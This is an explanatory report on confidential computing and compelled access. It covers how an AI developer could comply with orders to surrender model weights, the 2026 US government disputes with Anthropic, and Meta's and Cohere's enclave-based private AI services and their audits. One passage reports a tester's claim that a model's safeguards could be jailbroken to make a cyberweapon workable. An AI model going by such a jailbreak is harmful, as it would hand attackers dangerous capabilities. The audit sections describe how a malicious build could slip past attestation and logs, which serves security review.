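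The quickest way to comply is to hand over the training copy. An employee with access to the storage connects a set of disks and copies the file, which takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second. This requires no new code and doesn't involve the KMS or the enclaves. The government would need the developer's inference software to run the model, but the order could cover that too.

If the developer has destroyed its readable copies of the weights, it can still comply with the order by adding another enclave to its policy. The government sets up a server with genuine confidential-computing hardware and writes a program that fetches the data key, decrypts the weights and shows them to government staff. It sends the program's measurement to the developer, whose KMS administrator adds it to R, the list of reference values. The edit takes minutes, though the company's own approvals might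 take a day or more. The developer writes no software, but it would have to explain its file format and how programs request keys from its KMS. The developer could instead give a government official's account permission to decrypt.

A government that only wanted to run the model might not need the policy changed. The developer's existing loader has the same measurement on the government's servers as on the rented cluster, so the KMS would release the key to it there unless the policy also restricted which processors could request the key. The government could then run the model without having a readable copy of the weights.

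The remaining option is to approve an image (a packaged program) that exports the weights. The loader already obtains the key and decrypts the file, so one or two of the developer's engineers could add the few lines of code that save the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. With testing and review, this might take several days. The administrator then adds the new measurement to R, and the host starts the image. The host would see a normal start-up followed by a very large outgoing transfer.

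The times in this comparison are rough estimates:

| Recipient and method | Staff needed | Time | New work | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host copies the stored files | One storage engineer | Hours | None | Ciphertext |
| Host attacks the enclave | Firmware or hardware specialists | Weeks or longer | Substantial | The weights, if the attack works |
| Developer hands over its training copy | One storage administrator | Under an hour of copying | None | Readable weights |
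| Developer admits the government's enclave | A KMS administrator and any approvers | Hours to days | The government writes a program, with the developer's help | Readable weights |
| Developer approves an export image | One or two engineers and a KMS administrator | Days | A small program | Readable weights |

A more cautious developer could keep its KMS offline, require five approvals for each change and tie the key to particular processors. These measures would slow compliance and might give its lawyers a few days to ask a judge for a stay, but the developer would still be able to comply.

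### The hospital's own records

The enclave matters even less for the hospital, because its doctors use the original records in another system. If prosecutors order the hospital to produce three patients' records, a clerk can find and print them in an afternoon without anyone changing a policy or writing a program. The hospital probably has a department that handles such requests every week.

Moving every record into enclaves would make little difference. Doctors must read records to treat patients, so the hospital would have to approve some program that displays them, and the clerk could use that program. A developer can run a model without any employee looking at the weights, so it could give up its readable copies more easily than a hospital could.

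### The Defense Production Act threat

A demand for an AI model's weights is more likely to come from a government that wants the model for its own purposes than from a prosecutor, who seldom needs a copy. In 2026 the United States showed how hard it was willing to press a developer.

The legal instrument was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained its relevant powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Under Title I, the government routinely moves its orders to the front of a company's queue. It can also make a company accept a contract, and it can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and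 copper in the 1950s but has rarely used it since, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

Anthropic had sold its Claude model to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited using it for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) describes this as a demand for unrestricted military use.

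Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon never invoked the Act (Axios, *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight*, 2026). Instead, that Friday, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (2026) that the government had gone within days from treating Claude as indispensable to treating it as a danger.

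Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that Amazon and Google are both Pentagon contractors and supply Anthropic's computing. If they had obeyed, Anthropic would have lost the machines it needs to operate. A government can therefore put pressure on the owner through the host without asking the host to decrypt anything. Confidential computing does not defend against this, because its threat model excludes denial of service.

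The courts have since divided over the designation, which Hegseth made under two laws. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version in August 2026, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. The majority considered it reasonable to treat a supplier as a risk when its restrictions might cause military operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

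The appeals court had signaled early how much it would defer to the Pentagon. When it agreed to hear the case quickly, it weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts might show the same deference if a developer resisted a wartime order for its weights.

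### The Act's uncertain future

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and notes a lapse in October and November 2025. The Act was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee drafted an extension to 11 December for a stopgap spending law (*Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The version the Senate sent to the House, *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027*, kept a division of such extensions. GovCon Wire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* that the measure became law in early September. If Congress kept the committee's wording and passes no further extension, the government's power to compel contracts under Title I ends on 11 December 2026.

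A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, is before the House and would extend the DPA to September 2031. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill could limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This may be a weak restriction, because the president declares national emergencies. Nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August.

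Some members of Congress wanted a more direct response to the dispute. In March, the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026), a Democrat from Silicon Valley, announced an amendment to bar the Pentagon from retaliating against developers that put safeguards on high-risk technology. The amendment would have protected a company that refused to change its terms, but it was not aimed at orders to hand over model weights.

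### The export directive

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the letter ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

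The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyberweapon workable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

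The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export regulations that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. He considers three things the regulations might cover:

- The weights are the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users of an online model never receive them, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
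- The regulations arguably cover dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, because they define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items.
- It is doubtful that they cover all remote use of a model. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not reach that far.

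Whichever reading is right, the directive restricted access to the models but did not require Anthropic to give the government anything. Anthropic has since released successors to both models and made Fable 5.2 generally available with its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Whatever its present legal status, the June letter no longer keeps the company's latest models off the market.

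The episode shows how quickly an owner can use its control over access when a government tells it to. For a developer with its own KMS, the key-release policy would make a similar order easier to obey. The developer could remove every loader's measurement from R, and its enclaves would get no key the next time they started. If the order concerned foreign employees' access to the weights, the developer could take their accounts off the list of people permitted to decrypt.

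The government may formalise this kind of control. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the directive, describes a voluntary system in which companies submit models for cybersecurity tests 30 days before release. As of October 2026, the administration had not published its framework for AI models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

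### Which demands concerned weights

None of the publicly known demands in these disputes required Anthropic to hand over its weights. In his post announcing the designation, which Anthropic's court petition reproduces in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Hegseth called for "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. Those words alone could include the weights, but the negotiations were about how the military could use Claude, and the two demands Rozenshtein considered likely were for Claude without its contractual limits and for a version retrained without its built-in ones.

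| Government action | What it concerned | Would it make the developer surrender weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden-era reporting rule under Title VII of the Act, since rescinded | Information about training, safety tests and weights | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded | Permission to export weights | No, it restricted where they could go |
| Defense Production Act threat, February 2026 | Terms of use, and possibly retraining | No |
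| Supply chain designation, February and March 2026 | Whether the military and its contractors could buy from Anthropic | No |
| Export directive, June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to two models | No, it may have restricted who could see them |

This record shows that the American government will threaten an AI developer with compulsion, punish it for refusing and switch off its products at a few hours' notice, but not that the government has tried to seize a model. Better enclaves would not have changed the outcome of any of these disputes, because a developer can comply with a demand about how its model is used while the weights stay encrypted.

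### Existing products and new ones

If the government invoked the Defense Production Act to obtain weights, the legal outcome might depend on how the developer had to comply. Rozenshtein's analysis of the February threat depends on whether the government wants a product the company already makes or a new one. The Act clearly lets the government buy existing products ahead of other customers. Some agencies believe it also lets them order products a company doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it intended to grant it.

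The regulations partly support Baker. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under ambiguous laws.

Rozenshtein applied the distinction between an existing product and a new one to Claude's terms and training. Dropping the contractual limits leaves the model unchanged, so the government could call it the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could answer that it sells no such service to anyone. Retraining the model looks much more like making a new product. The same reasoning extends to the three ways of surrendering weights, but no court has ruled on any of them, so the analysis below is not settled law.

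A developer would probably find it hardest to resist handing over a training copy, because the file already exists and copying it takes no engineering. The government could argue that weights are materials within the allocation power. The developer would answer that it sells access to a model and has never supplied weights to a customer. That argument is respectable under the regulation, and stronger for a company that offers only an online service than for one that already licenses weights to others.

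An order to admit the government's enclave falls in between. The developer has to change a setting and give some technical help, but the government writes the program. If the developer already ships encrypted models to customers' premises and releases keys to their enclaves, the government could call itself another customer. That comparison fails if the government's program is designed to reveal the weights, since ordinary customers can use the model but not copy it.

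The developer's best case is against an order to build and approve an export image, because it would have to write software that it has never sold and whose only purpose is to defeat the developer's own security. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and the comparison seems at least as close here. The developer could also argue that the order forces it to express something it rejects in code. But the government would have an express power to compel production, which the FBI lacked in the Apple cases. It could also point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, and that the new program is only a few lines long.

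The government chooses what to demand, so a strong objection to the export image does little to help a developer that still has a readable copy on its disks. If the developer destroyed its readable copies, the government would have to rely on demands that are easier to contest. Encrypting everything therefore improves the developer's legal position, but the developer would still be technically able to comply.

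Congress could weaken that position. The right to reject orders for items not supplied comes from a regulation, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would let officials "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies. It is unclear whether officials could use this power to suspend the right of refusal, but a government that wanted a model would have reason to try.

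Rozenshtein expects a company that received a formal order to comply under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and to ask a court at once for a temporary restraining order. That approach suits a dispute about use, since a company that wins can reinstate its restrictions, but it works badly for a dispute about weights. Even if a judge orders the government to delete its readable copy, the developer has no reliable way to confirm that every copy is gone, so it would need the restraining order before the half-hour of copying began.

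The distinction between existing and new products applies under the Defense Production Act. In an ordinary lawsuit or criminal investigation, a court would ask whether the weights were relevant to the case and whether the developer controlled them. The developer could hardly deny having control, however it produced a copy.

### Why security plans recommend enclaves anyway

Confidential computing does not protect a data owner from a court order. This may seem odd, because specialists in protecting AI models recommend it as a defence against the world's most capable states.

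The RAND report on securing model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic use as a benchmark, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 professionals who take easy opportunities, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 covers the routine operations of leading state hacking organisations, and level 5 their top priorities. None of the levels requires a developer to be able to withstand a lawful order from its own government, so a developer could reach level 5 and still comply with such an order.

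Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) addresses misuse, in which someone causes harm with a model against its developer's intent. Securing the weights is one way to keep dangerous capabilities from such people. Such measures do not apply when a developer hands over its weights under an order, because the developer intends the transfer, however reluctantly. A field-wide research agenda published in July 2026 also recommends confidential computing against state attackers.

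Theft and compulsion differ in what each security measure does:

| Measure | Against a thief or a dishonest employee | When a court orders the developer to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting weights in memory | Stops the host's staff and intruders from copying them | The developer decrypts the file elsewhere |
| Requiring two people to approve a policy change | Stops one corrupt employee | The company instructs both people |
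| Limiting how fast data can leave the data centre | Makes it slow and conspicuous to smuggle out two terabytes | The company lifts the limit or ships disks |
| Destroying readable copies | Leaves nothing unencrypted to steal | The company changes the policy or writes an export image |
| Logging every key release | Helps to trace the theft | Records that the company complied |

Each measure blocks actions the company has not approved, but the order forces the company to approve them. The recommendations are still sound protection against theft. Foreign states have strong reasons to steal leading models, and a developer that neglected its enclaves because they cannot stop a subpoena would leave its weights exposed to anyone who could bribe a technician.

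Confidential computing also gives owners some protection against compulsion, most clearly when they rent machines abroad. Suppose an American developer runs its model in a data centre in a country where it has no office, staff or assets. That country's government can order the local host to copy the weights, but it will receive only ciphertext. It can threaten to close the data centre, but it has little power to make the developer change its key-release policy.

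A foreign government might also threaten the family of one of the developer's engineers and secretly order her to add a measurement to R. Her company has not approved the change, so the rule requiring a second approver works as it would against a thief. She cannot carry out the order alone, and her employer may learn of it when the second approver asks why the policy needs to change.

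## Services that shut out the company running them

A developer ordered to surrender its weights can comply because it controls how they are decrypted. Apple and Meta appear to have built AI services that don't give them that kind of control over users' questions. Both companies write the software and run the servers that answer the questions, but say they cannot read them. If so, one company can be developer, host and service provider at once and still have no readable questions to hand over.

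Technology companies already encrypt messages, phones and backups so that the companies themselves cannot read the data. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls those projects relatively simple because no server had to process the data. But a chatbot's server has to process the user's question, since the largest models need more computing power than a phone has. Apple and Meta therefore decrypt the question inside an enclave, after the user's phone checks the enclave.

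### How the phone checks the server

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for its devices. Green explains in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* that the requests go to trusted hardware in Apple's data centres, that the hardware keeps no long-term data, and that each connection goes to a different, randomly chosen server. The phone sends a request only if the server's attestation matches an entry in a public record of approved builds, and it encrypts the request so that only a server that passes this check can read it.

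Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp, Private Processing, in April 2025. It first summarised unread messages and suggested wording. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe how Meta extended it in May 2026 to whole conversations with its chatbot, under the name Incognito Chat. The servers combine AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, a connection works roughly like this:

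1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, a token that proves it belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, runs. Fastly can see who is connecting but not what they send. It removes the phone's internet address before passing the request on.
3. Meta's gateway checks the token and chooses an enclave without knowing whose request it is.
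4. The enclave generates a new pair of keys and returns a signed attestation report. The report covers the public key and a number that the phone has just supplied.
5. The WhatsApp app checks AMD's signature, the freshness of the report and the measurements. It also looks for a signature from Cloudflare, a third company, which shows that Meta has entered this build in a log that Cloudflare keeps.
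6. If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts the question with a key that only it and the enclave have. Otherwise it closes the connection.
7. The enclave decrypts the question, runs the model, encrypts the answer and discards the conversation. Because it remembers nothing, the phone resends the conversation so far with each new question.

The phone applies almost the same rule as a developer's KMS. If L is the set of builds in Cloudflare's log that have not expired and that Meta has not revoked, then:

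send the question ⇔ Valid(σ) ∧ Fresh(n) ∧ m ∈ L

Meta can add builds to L, just as a developer can add measurements to R. Cloudflare gives each submission a timestamp, a serial number and a signature, but does not judge whether the code is safe. Meta therefore keeps one of the four points of control, the ability to get new code approved, so on a strict test it is not shut out. The log is meant to expose misuse of that power. Meta says it wants any attempt to weaken the protection either to stop the phone from sending or to become "publicly discoverable".

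### Why it works for questions and not for weights

Three conditions make this arrangement possible. The secret comes from the user, who types it on her own phone. The company has never had a readable copy, so it has no backup to search. The check that releases the secret runs outside the company's servers, so an administrator at Meta cannot switch it off by changing a setting in a data centre.

An ordinary chatbot fails the second condition because its provider receives every question in readable form. This exposed OpenAI to a court order over its users' chats. While fighting the order, the company announced plans for encryption on the user's device. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes OpenAI as saying this would keep conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also proposed giving conversations with AI something like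 the confidentiality of conversations with a lawyer. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* supports the idea but argues that it needs "a credible technical floor", since a provider's promise is not enough.

A developer's own weights ordinarily meet none of the three conditions:

| Condition | A user's question in Private Processing | A developer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| The secret begins outside the company | Yes, on the user's phone | No, on the developer's training machines |
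| The company never had a readable copy | Yes | No, training produced one |
| The release check runs outside the company's servers | Yes, in the app | No, in the developer's KMS |

Meta's enclaves hold the weights of Meta's model in the same protected memory as the user's question. Meta records a digest of the weights in Cloudflare's log, but it classes the weights themselves as private and does not publish them. The enclave hides the question from Meta but not the weights, because Meta put them there and has its own copy.

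### Cohere's version for businesses

The Canadian AI company Cohere sells a similar service to businesses. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere added confidential computing on 16 September 2026 to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated copy of Cohere's models. The service runs on Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud company can see a customer's data, and that only the customer holds the keys to decrypt the answers.

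The first two conditions hold if the system works as Cohere describes, because the questions begin with the customer and reach Cohere's machines encrypted. The third is less certain. Cohere's director of serving inference told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report. If the report arrives with the answer, the customer learns where its question went only after sending it. To refuse a bad machine, the customer's software has to check the machine before sending the question. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on every request or only when the machine starts.

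The protection also depends on who decides what counts as approved. Intel's Trust Authority, a verification service, holds Cohere's approved values and confirms that a machine matches them. A customer that accepts Intel's result without checking further relies on Cohere's choice of code and on Intel's honesty in checking it. Customers can use open-source tools to check for themselves, and Cohere plans to publish the software that serves its models so that auditors can confirm it does not record or export data.

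A dedicated service also makes it easier to target one customer. WhatsApp users share a pool of servers, so a changed build there would affect many people. Cohere could in principle install a changed build for one customer without affecting the others.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Private Processing before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe a month's work by six consultants in February 2025. They had the source code and access to working machines, and they assumed that the attackers might be Meta's own staff with physical access to the servers. They found 28 flaws:

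| Outcome | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity | For information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Several of the serious flaws let an attacker change what the enclave did without changing its measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that the enclave loaded some settings after the hardware had measured it. A dishonest employee could use one of those settings to load extra code that copied every message to another server, and the attestation would still look valid. The host could also supply false tables describing the hardware and use them to read protected memory. The Ritual engineer was worried about the same kind of table on Google's cloud. Meta now restricts the settings and includes the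 tables in the measurement.

Two other flaws, which Meta has fixed, were in the phone's checks. The reports contained no fresh number from the phone, so someone who broke into one enclave could have replayed its report indefinitely from a fake server. The app also failed to check which of Meta's logs a build came from, so an engineer could have registered a malicious build in a test log that nobody watched, and phones would have accepted it.

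Christakis and Swire write that Meta fixed all eight high-severity flaws before launch, but the audit's own review of the fixes lists two of them as only partly resolved. Both bear on what outsiders can verify:

- The attestation proved that a machine had a genuine AMD chip, but not that the machine was Meta's. Someone who had extracted the key from any such chip could pose as a Meta server. Meta now publishes the identity of each authorised processor in Cloudflare's log, which narrows the opening, though outsiders cannot confirm that nobody has tampered with those processors.
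- The enclave's builds were not reproducible, so outsiders could not match them to source code. Meta has since tightened its internal build process and published more of the source, but it had not fully solved the problem by the end of the audit.

Meta also did not resolve the auditors' warning that the tokenizer might leak users' text through its pattern of memory use. Hornetz and colleagues later exploited this weakness on Intel hardware. Meta, which uses AMD hardware, told the auditors it would follow the research and keep hardening its systems.

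Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can support private AI features if engineers get a great many details right. A second audit, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), covered the message-summary service. According to Christakis and Swire, NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the service keeps no messages, and warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and Fastly not colluding.

The audits mainly considered dishonest staff and hackers, but Hess and colleagues note that some outside attackers may have "legal authority to demand surveillance or data". Such an attacker could direct Meta to use its powers over the build, the app and the servers.

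### An order to publish a changed build

If a court ordered Meta to record a suspect's conversations with its chatbot, Meta's engineers could write a version of the enclave software that copies conversations to a server investigators can reach. Meta would submit the new version's measurement to Cloudflare, receive a signature and install the software. Users' phones would accept it because its measurement would be in the log. Cloudflare would not need to know about the order, because it signs the measurement without inspecting the program.

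A new entry would appear in the log straight away, but it would look ordinary because Meta releases a new base image for its enclaves about once a week. To find the recording code, researchers would have to examine the program, which Meta makes available to "eligible researchers". Meta can delay that release, typically for up to 90 days, when the build contains a security fix that another company has not yet announced. According to Hess and colleagues, phones stop accepting an enclave image three weeks after Cloudflare signs it. A compelled build could therefore record data and expire before any outsider had seen it.

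If a secrecy order stopped Meta from ever releasing the file, the log would contain an entry with no matching program, which a persistent researcher might notice. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay before release, and that an independent reviewer vouch for any build Meta had to withhold.

Reviewers might miss tampering even if they had the file. The auditors imagined an engineer altering the start-up code so that it compared only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. The engineer could then substitute a malicious component without causing any visible difference in normal tests. Without reproducible builds, reviewers would have little chance of spotting the change.

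The auditors applied a standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run for a time, provided that someone is likely to discover it later. The risk of discovery should deter an employee who fears being caught, and should deter Meta from spying on its own initiative. It is a weaker deterrent to a government, which may not mind if researchers discover the code after the investigation is over.

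Meta could at least make a good legal argument that the order was far too broad, because the build would handle other people's conversations as well as the suspect's. The government could ask for code that recorded only conversations mentioning the suspect's name, but researchers would eventually obtain the program and might find the name in it.

### An order to change the app

The phone's checks are only as reliable as the app that performs them, and Meta writes the app. The app contains AMD's root key, Cloudflare's public key and the rules for accepting a server. A changed version could accept builds that are not in the log, or copy the question before encrypting it. Cloudflare's log would show nothing unusual in either case, because it records the software on Meta's servers, not on phones.

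If Meta sent the changed app to everyone, any researcher could download and examine it, but hardly anyone would have a copy if it went only to the suspect. Meta distributes WhatsApp through Apple's and Google's app stores, so it would probably need their help to send one person a special version, unless it hid a switch in everyone's copy. Private Processing does not try to stop an attack on the stores that gives different users different versions, according to Hess and colleagues.

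WhatsApp's ordinary messages have the same weakness, since the app has to show them to the user in readable form. Adding the AI feature does not make this route easier. Apple controls more of the system than WhatsApp does, because it writes and distributes the iPhone's operating system as well as running the servers. An order to Apple would not need a separate app store's cooperation.

An American order of this kind would revive the 2016 argument over whether the FBI could make Apple write special iPhone software, which the courts never settled. British law is more explicit. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue secret notices that require a provider to change how its system works.

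### An order aimed at one user

Investigators might instead break into one of Meta's servers, perhaps with the kind of memory attack that defeated AMD's protections in 2025, and then want Meta to send the suspect's requests there. The anonymous credential and the relay are meant to prevent this by hiding from Meta whose request it is handling, so that it cannot send a particular person's requests to a chosen machine.

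The auditors found ways round this protection. Meta could have given the suspect's phone its own encryption key and recognised any request that used it. Phones now get their keys from Fastly, which is supposed to give everyone the same ones. When the audit ended, an engineer could still send all the traffic from the suspect's region to a single data centre and compare when the suspect's phone collected a credential with when someone used one. Meta replied that this would be difficult once the service had many users.

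Without a way to steer the suspect's traffic, investigators would have to compromise many servers and wait. If they control a fraction f of the servers and the suspect starts s sessions, each on a server chosen independently at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^s

If investigators controlled one server in a hundred, their chance of capturing at least one of the suspect's sessions would be about 39% after 50 sessions and 95% after 300. A captured session would include the earlier part of the conversation, because the phone resends it. But the investigators would also collect strangers' conversations, and would have to identify the suspect's by its content.

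A court could make it much easier to pick out a suspect by ordering Fastly and Meta to cooperate, since Fastly knows who is connecting and Meta knows which server receives each request. Their contract forbids such cooperation, but a contract offers little protection against a court order, and both companies are American. Meta also says that some features now send requests directly to the chosen server after the first connection, which may reveal the user's internet address. For those features, it relies on random selection, a minimum number of servers and limits on retries.

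Meta and Cloudflare together could sign a build and leave it out of the public log. Some transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which ties entries together mathematically so that a missing or altered one can be detected, but Cloudflare's is a simple list. Meta told the auditors that such an attack already requires two companies to cooperate, and that future versions will let outsiders check the log cryptographically.

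A user who suspects misconduct has one way to detect it. WhatsApp can produce a report on the phone, but this feature is off by default. The report includes the server's attestation and Cloudflare's signature, which a researcher could compare with the public log.

| What a court orders | What the public record would show |
|---|---|
| Meta publishes a build that records conversations | A new log entry at once, and the code when Meta releases the file |
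| Meta changes the app for everyone | Nothing in the log, but anyone can examine the new app |
| Meta changes the app for one person | Nothing, unless someone examines that person's phone |
| Meta and Fastly identify one user's requests | Nothing |
| Meta and Cloudflare hide a build | Nothing in the log, though a user's own report could expose it |

### What Meta could hand over without changing anything

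An ordinary order for stored records would produce very little of a user's conversations because the enclave keeps none, but some text does become readable outside it. When the model needs current information, it writes a search query, which the enclave sends in readable form through Meta's other servers to a search company. Meta allows up to five queries per question, each no longer than 100 characters, does not link them to the user's identity, and lets users turn searching off. When a user reports an answer to Meta, that exchange also becomes readable.

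Meta could also withdraw the protection openly. Christakis and Swire point out that Meta ended optional encryption of private messages on Instagram in the same month it announced Incognito Chat. The company said few people used the encryption, while some commentators suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups. Christakis and Swire expect law enforcement to demand that companies keep the ability to read their own chatbots' conversations. They also note that a company that can't read conversations can't report a user who is planning violence, although the model and the filters inside the enclave can still refuse to help.

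### The argument over end-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipients of a message can read it. Specialists disagree about whether a service can use enclaves and still claim this protection. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024), written before Private Processing existed, rules out using encrypted messages to train shared models. Other processing may be compatible with end-to-end encryption if it happens on the user's device whenever possible. Processing off the device must not let anyone else see or use the content, and the service may use it only to answer that user's request. The paper also recommends that AI features generally stay off until the user turns them on.

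Private Processing is designed to meet most of these conditions. Meta says that it is optional, that Meta doesn't train models on the conversations and that nobody else can see them. Web searches meet the conditions less well. Knodel and colleagues' strict definition of confidentiality requires that outsiders learn nothing derived from a message. They observe that even the link previews in many messaging apps break this rule. A search query drawn from a private conversation also breaks it.

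Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) present the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. They contrast enclaves with end-to-end encryption, which helps give users mathematical guarantees that the company cannot read their messages. They are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the user's device. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which introduces an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, is harsher. It calls the promises of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and also recommends keeping the AI on the user's own equipment. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* adds that people treat an AI assistant as their own tool, although it belongs to a company that controls access to the data.

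Meta concedes part of this in its guide, where it writes that Private Processing aims for the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption but uses different technology with "different security guarantees". Meta intends the system for tasks that a phone cannot handle. Christakis and Swire take a middle position, calling it "operator-blind processing" and considering it the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption for a service that has to compute on a server.

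The critics have the stronger argument about compulsion. When two people exchange encrypted messages, a court that wants WhatsApp to reveal the contents has to target the app or the phones. With Private Processing, the text is also readable for a moment in Meta's data centre, so the court could target the build, the hardware or the log too. But investigators still have far more to do than with an ordinary chatbot, whose provider can look up a conversation and print it.

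### Orders to the user

None of this protects the user from an order addressed to her. If she asked WhatsApp to summarise her messages, the messages are still on her phone. An Incognito Chat conversation disappears when she closes it, but a saved report may contain what she asked and what the model answered. An individual in the United States may be able to refuse to unlock her phone under the Fifth Amendment. A company that uses Cohere's Model Vault has no such privilege, and it probably keeps many of its questions and answers in its own files.

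Investigators may not need the user's cooperation. German customs investigators have linked a police computer to suspects' messaging accounts, as if it were the suspect's own laptop, so they receive the messages without breaking the encryption. Schneier (2026), in *Using Device Linking to Eavesdrop on WhatsApp and Signal*, cites reports that they do this by handling the phone or intercepting a verification code. A similar approach might work on any AI service that lets users read their conversations on a second device. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, now runs a chatbot called Confer whose conversations only the user can read, according to Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*. Such a service still has to let the user read her conversations to be useful.

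A government could make Meta copy the weights of the model behind Incognito Chat from its own storage, without approval from any user's phone. To obtain a user's conversation, a court would have to make Meta change its software, enlist another company or attack its own servers.

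## Whether a developer can remove its own access

A court can order a developer to surrender its weights because the developer writes the key-release policy and approves the code. A developer could give up these powers, since the hardware doesn't require the owner of a secret to keep them. Meta has partly done this for its users' questions. To put its weights beyond its own reach, a developer would have to give up its readable copies, its keys, and its control over the policy and the code. No leading AI company appears to have done all of this.

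### Computers that resist their owners

The idea of hardware that resists its owner dates back to at least the early 2000s, when Microsoft and an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, planned to build isolated memory, protected key storage and attestation into ordinary PCs. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), the Electronic Frontier Foundation's response, welcomed most of the plan, which would have kept a virus from reading someone's diary. It objected to attestation because that would let outsiders check what software a person was running.

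Some banks at the time accepted only Microsoft's browser, but a customer could set a different browser to identify itself as Microsoft's without the bank knowing. With attestation, the bank would get an accurate report or none at all. A music company could likewise refuse to send a song to any program that didn't enforce its copying restrictions. Schoen complained that the design sometimes treated the computer's owner as "just another attacker or adversary".

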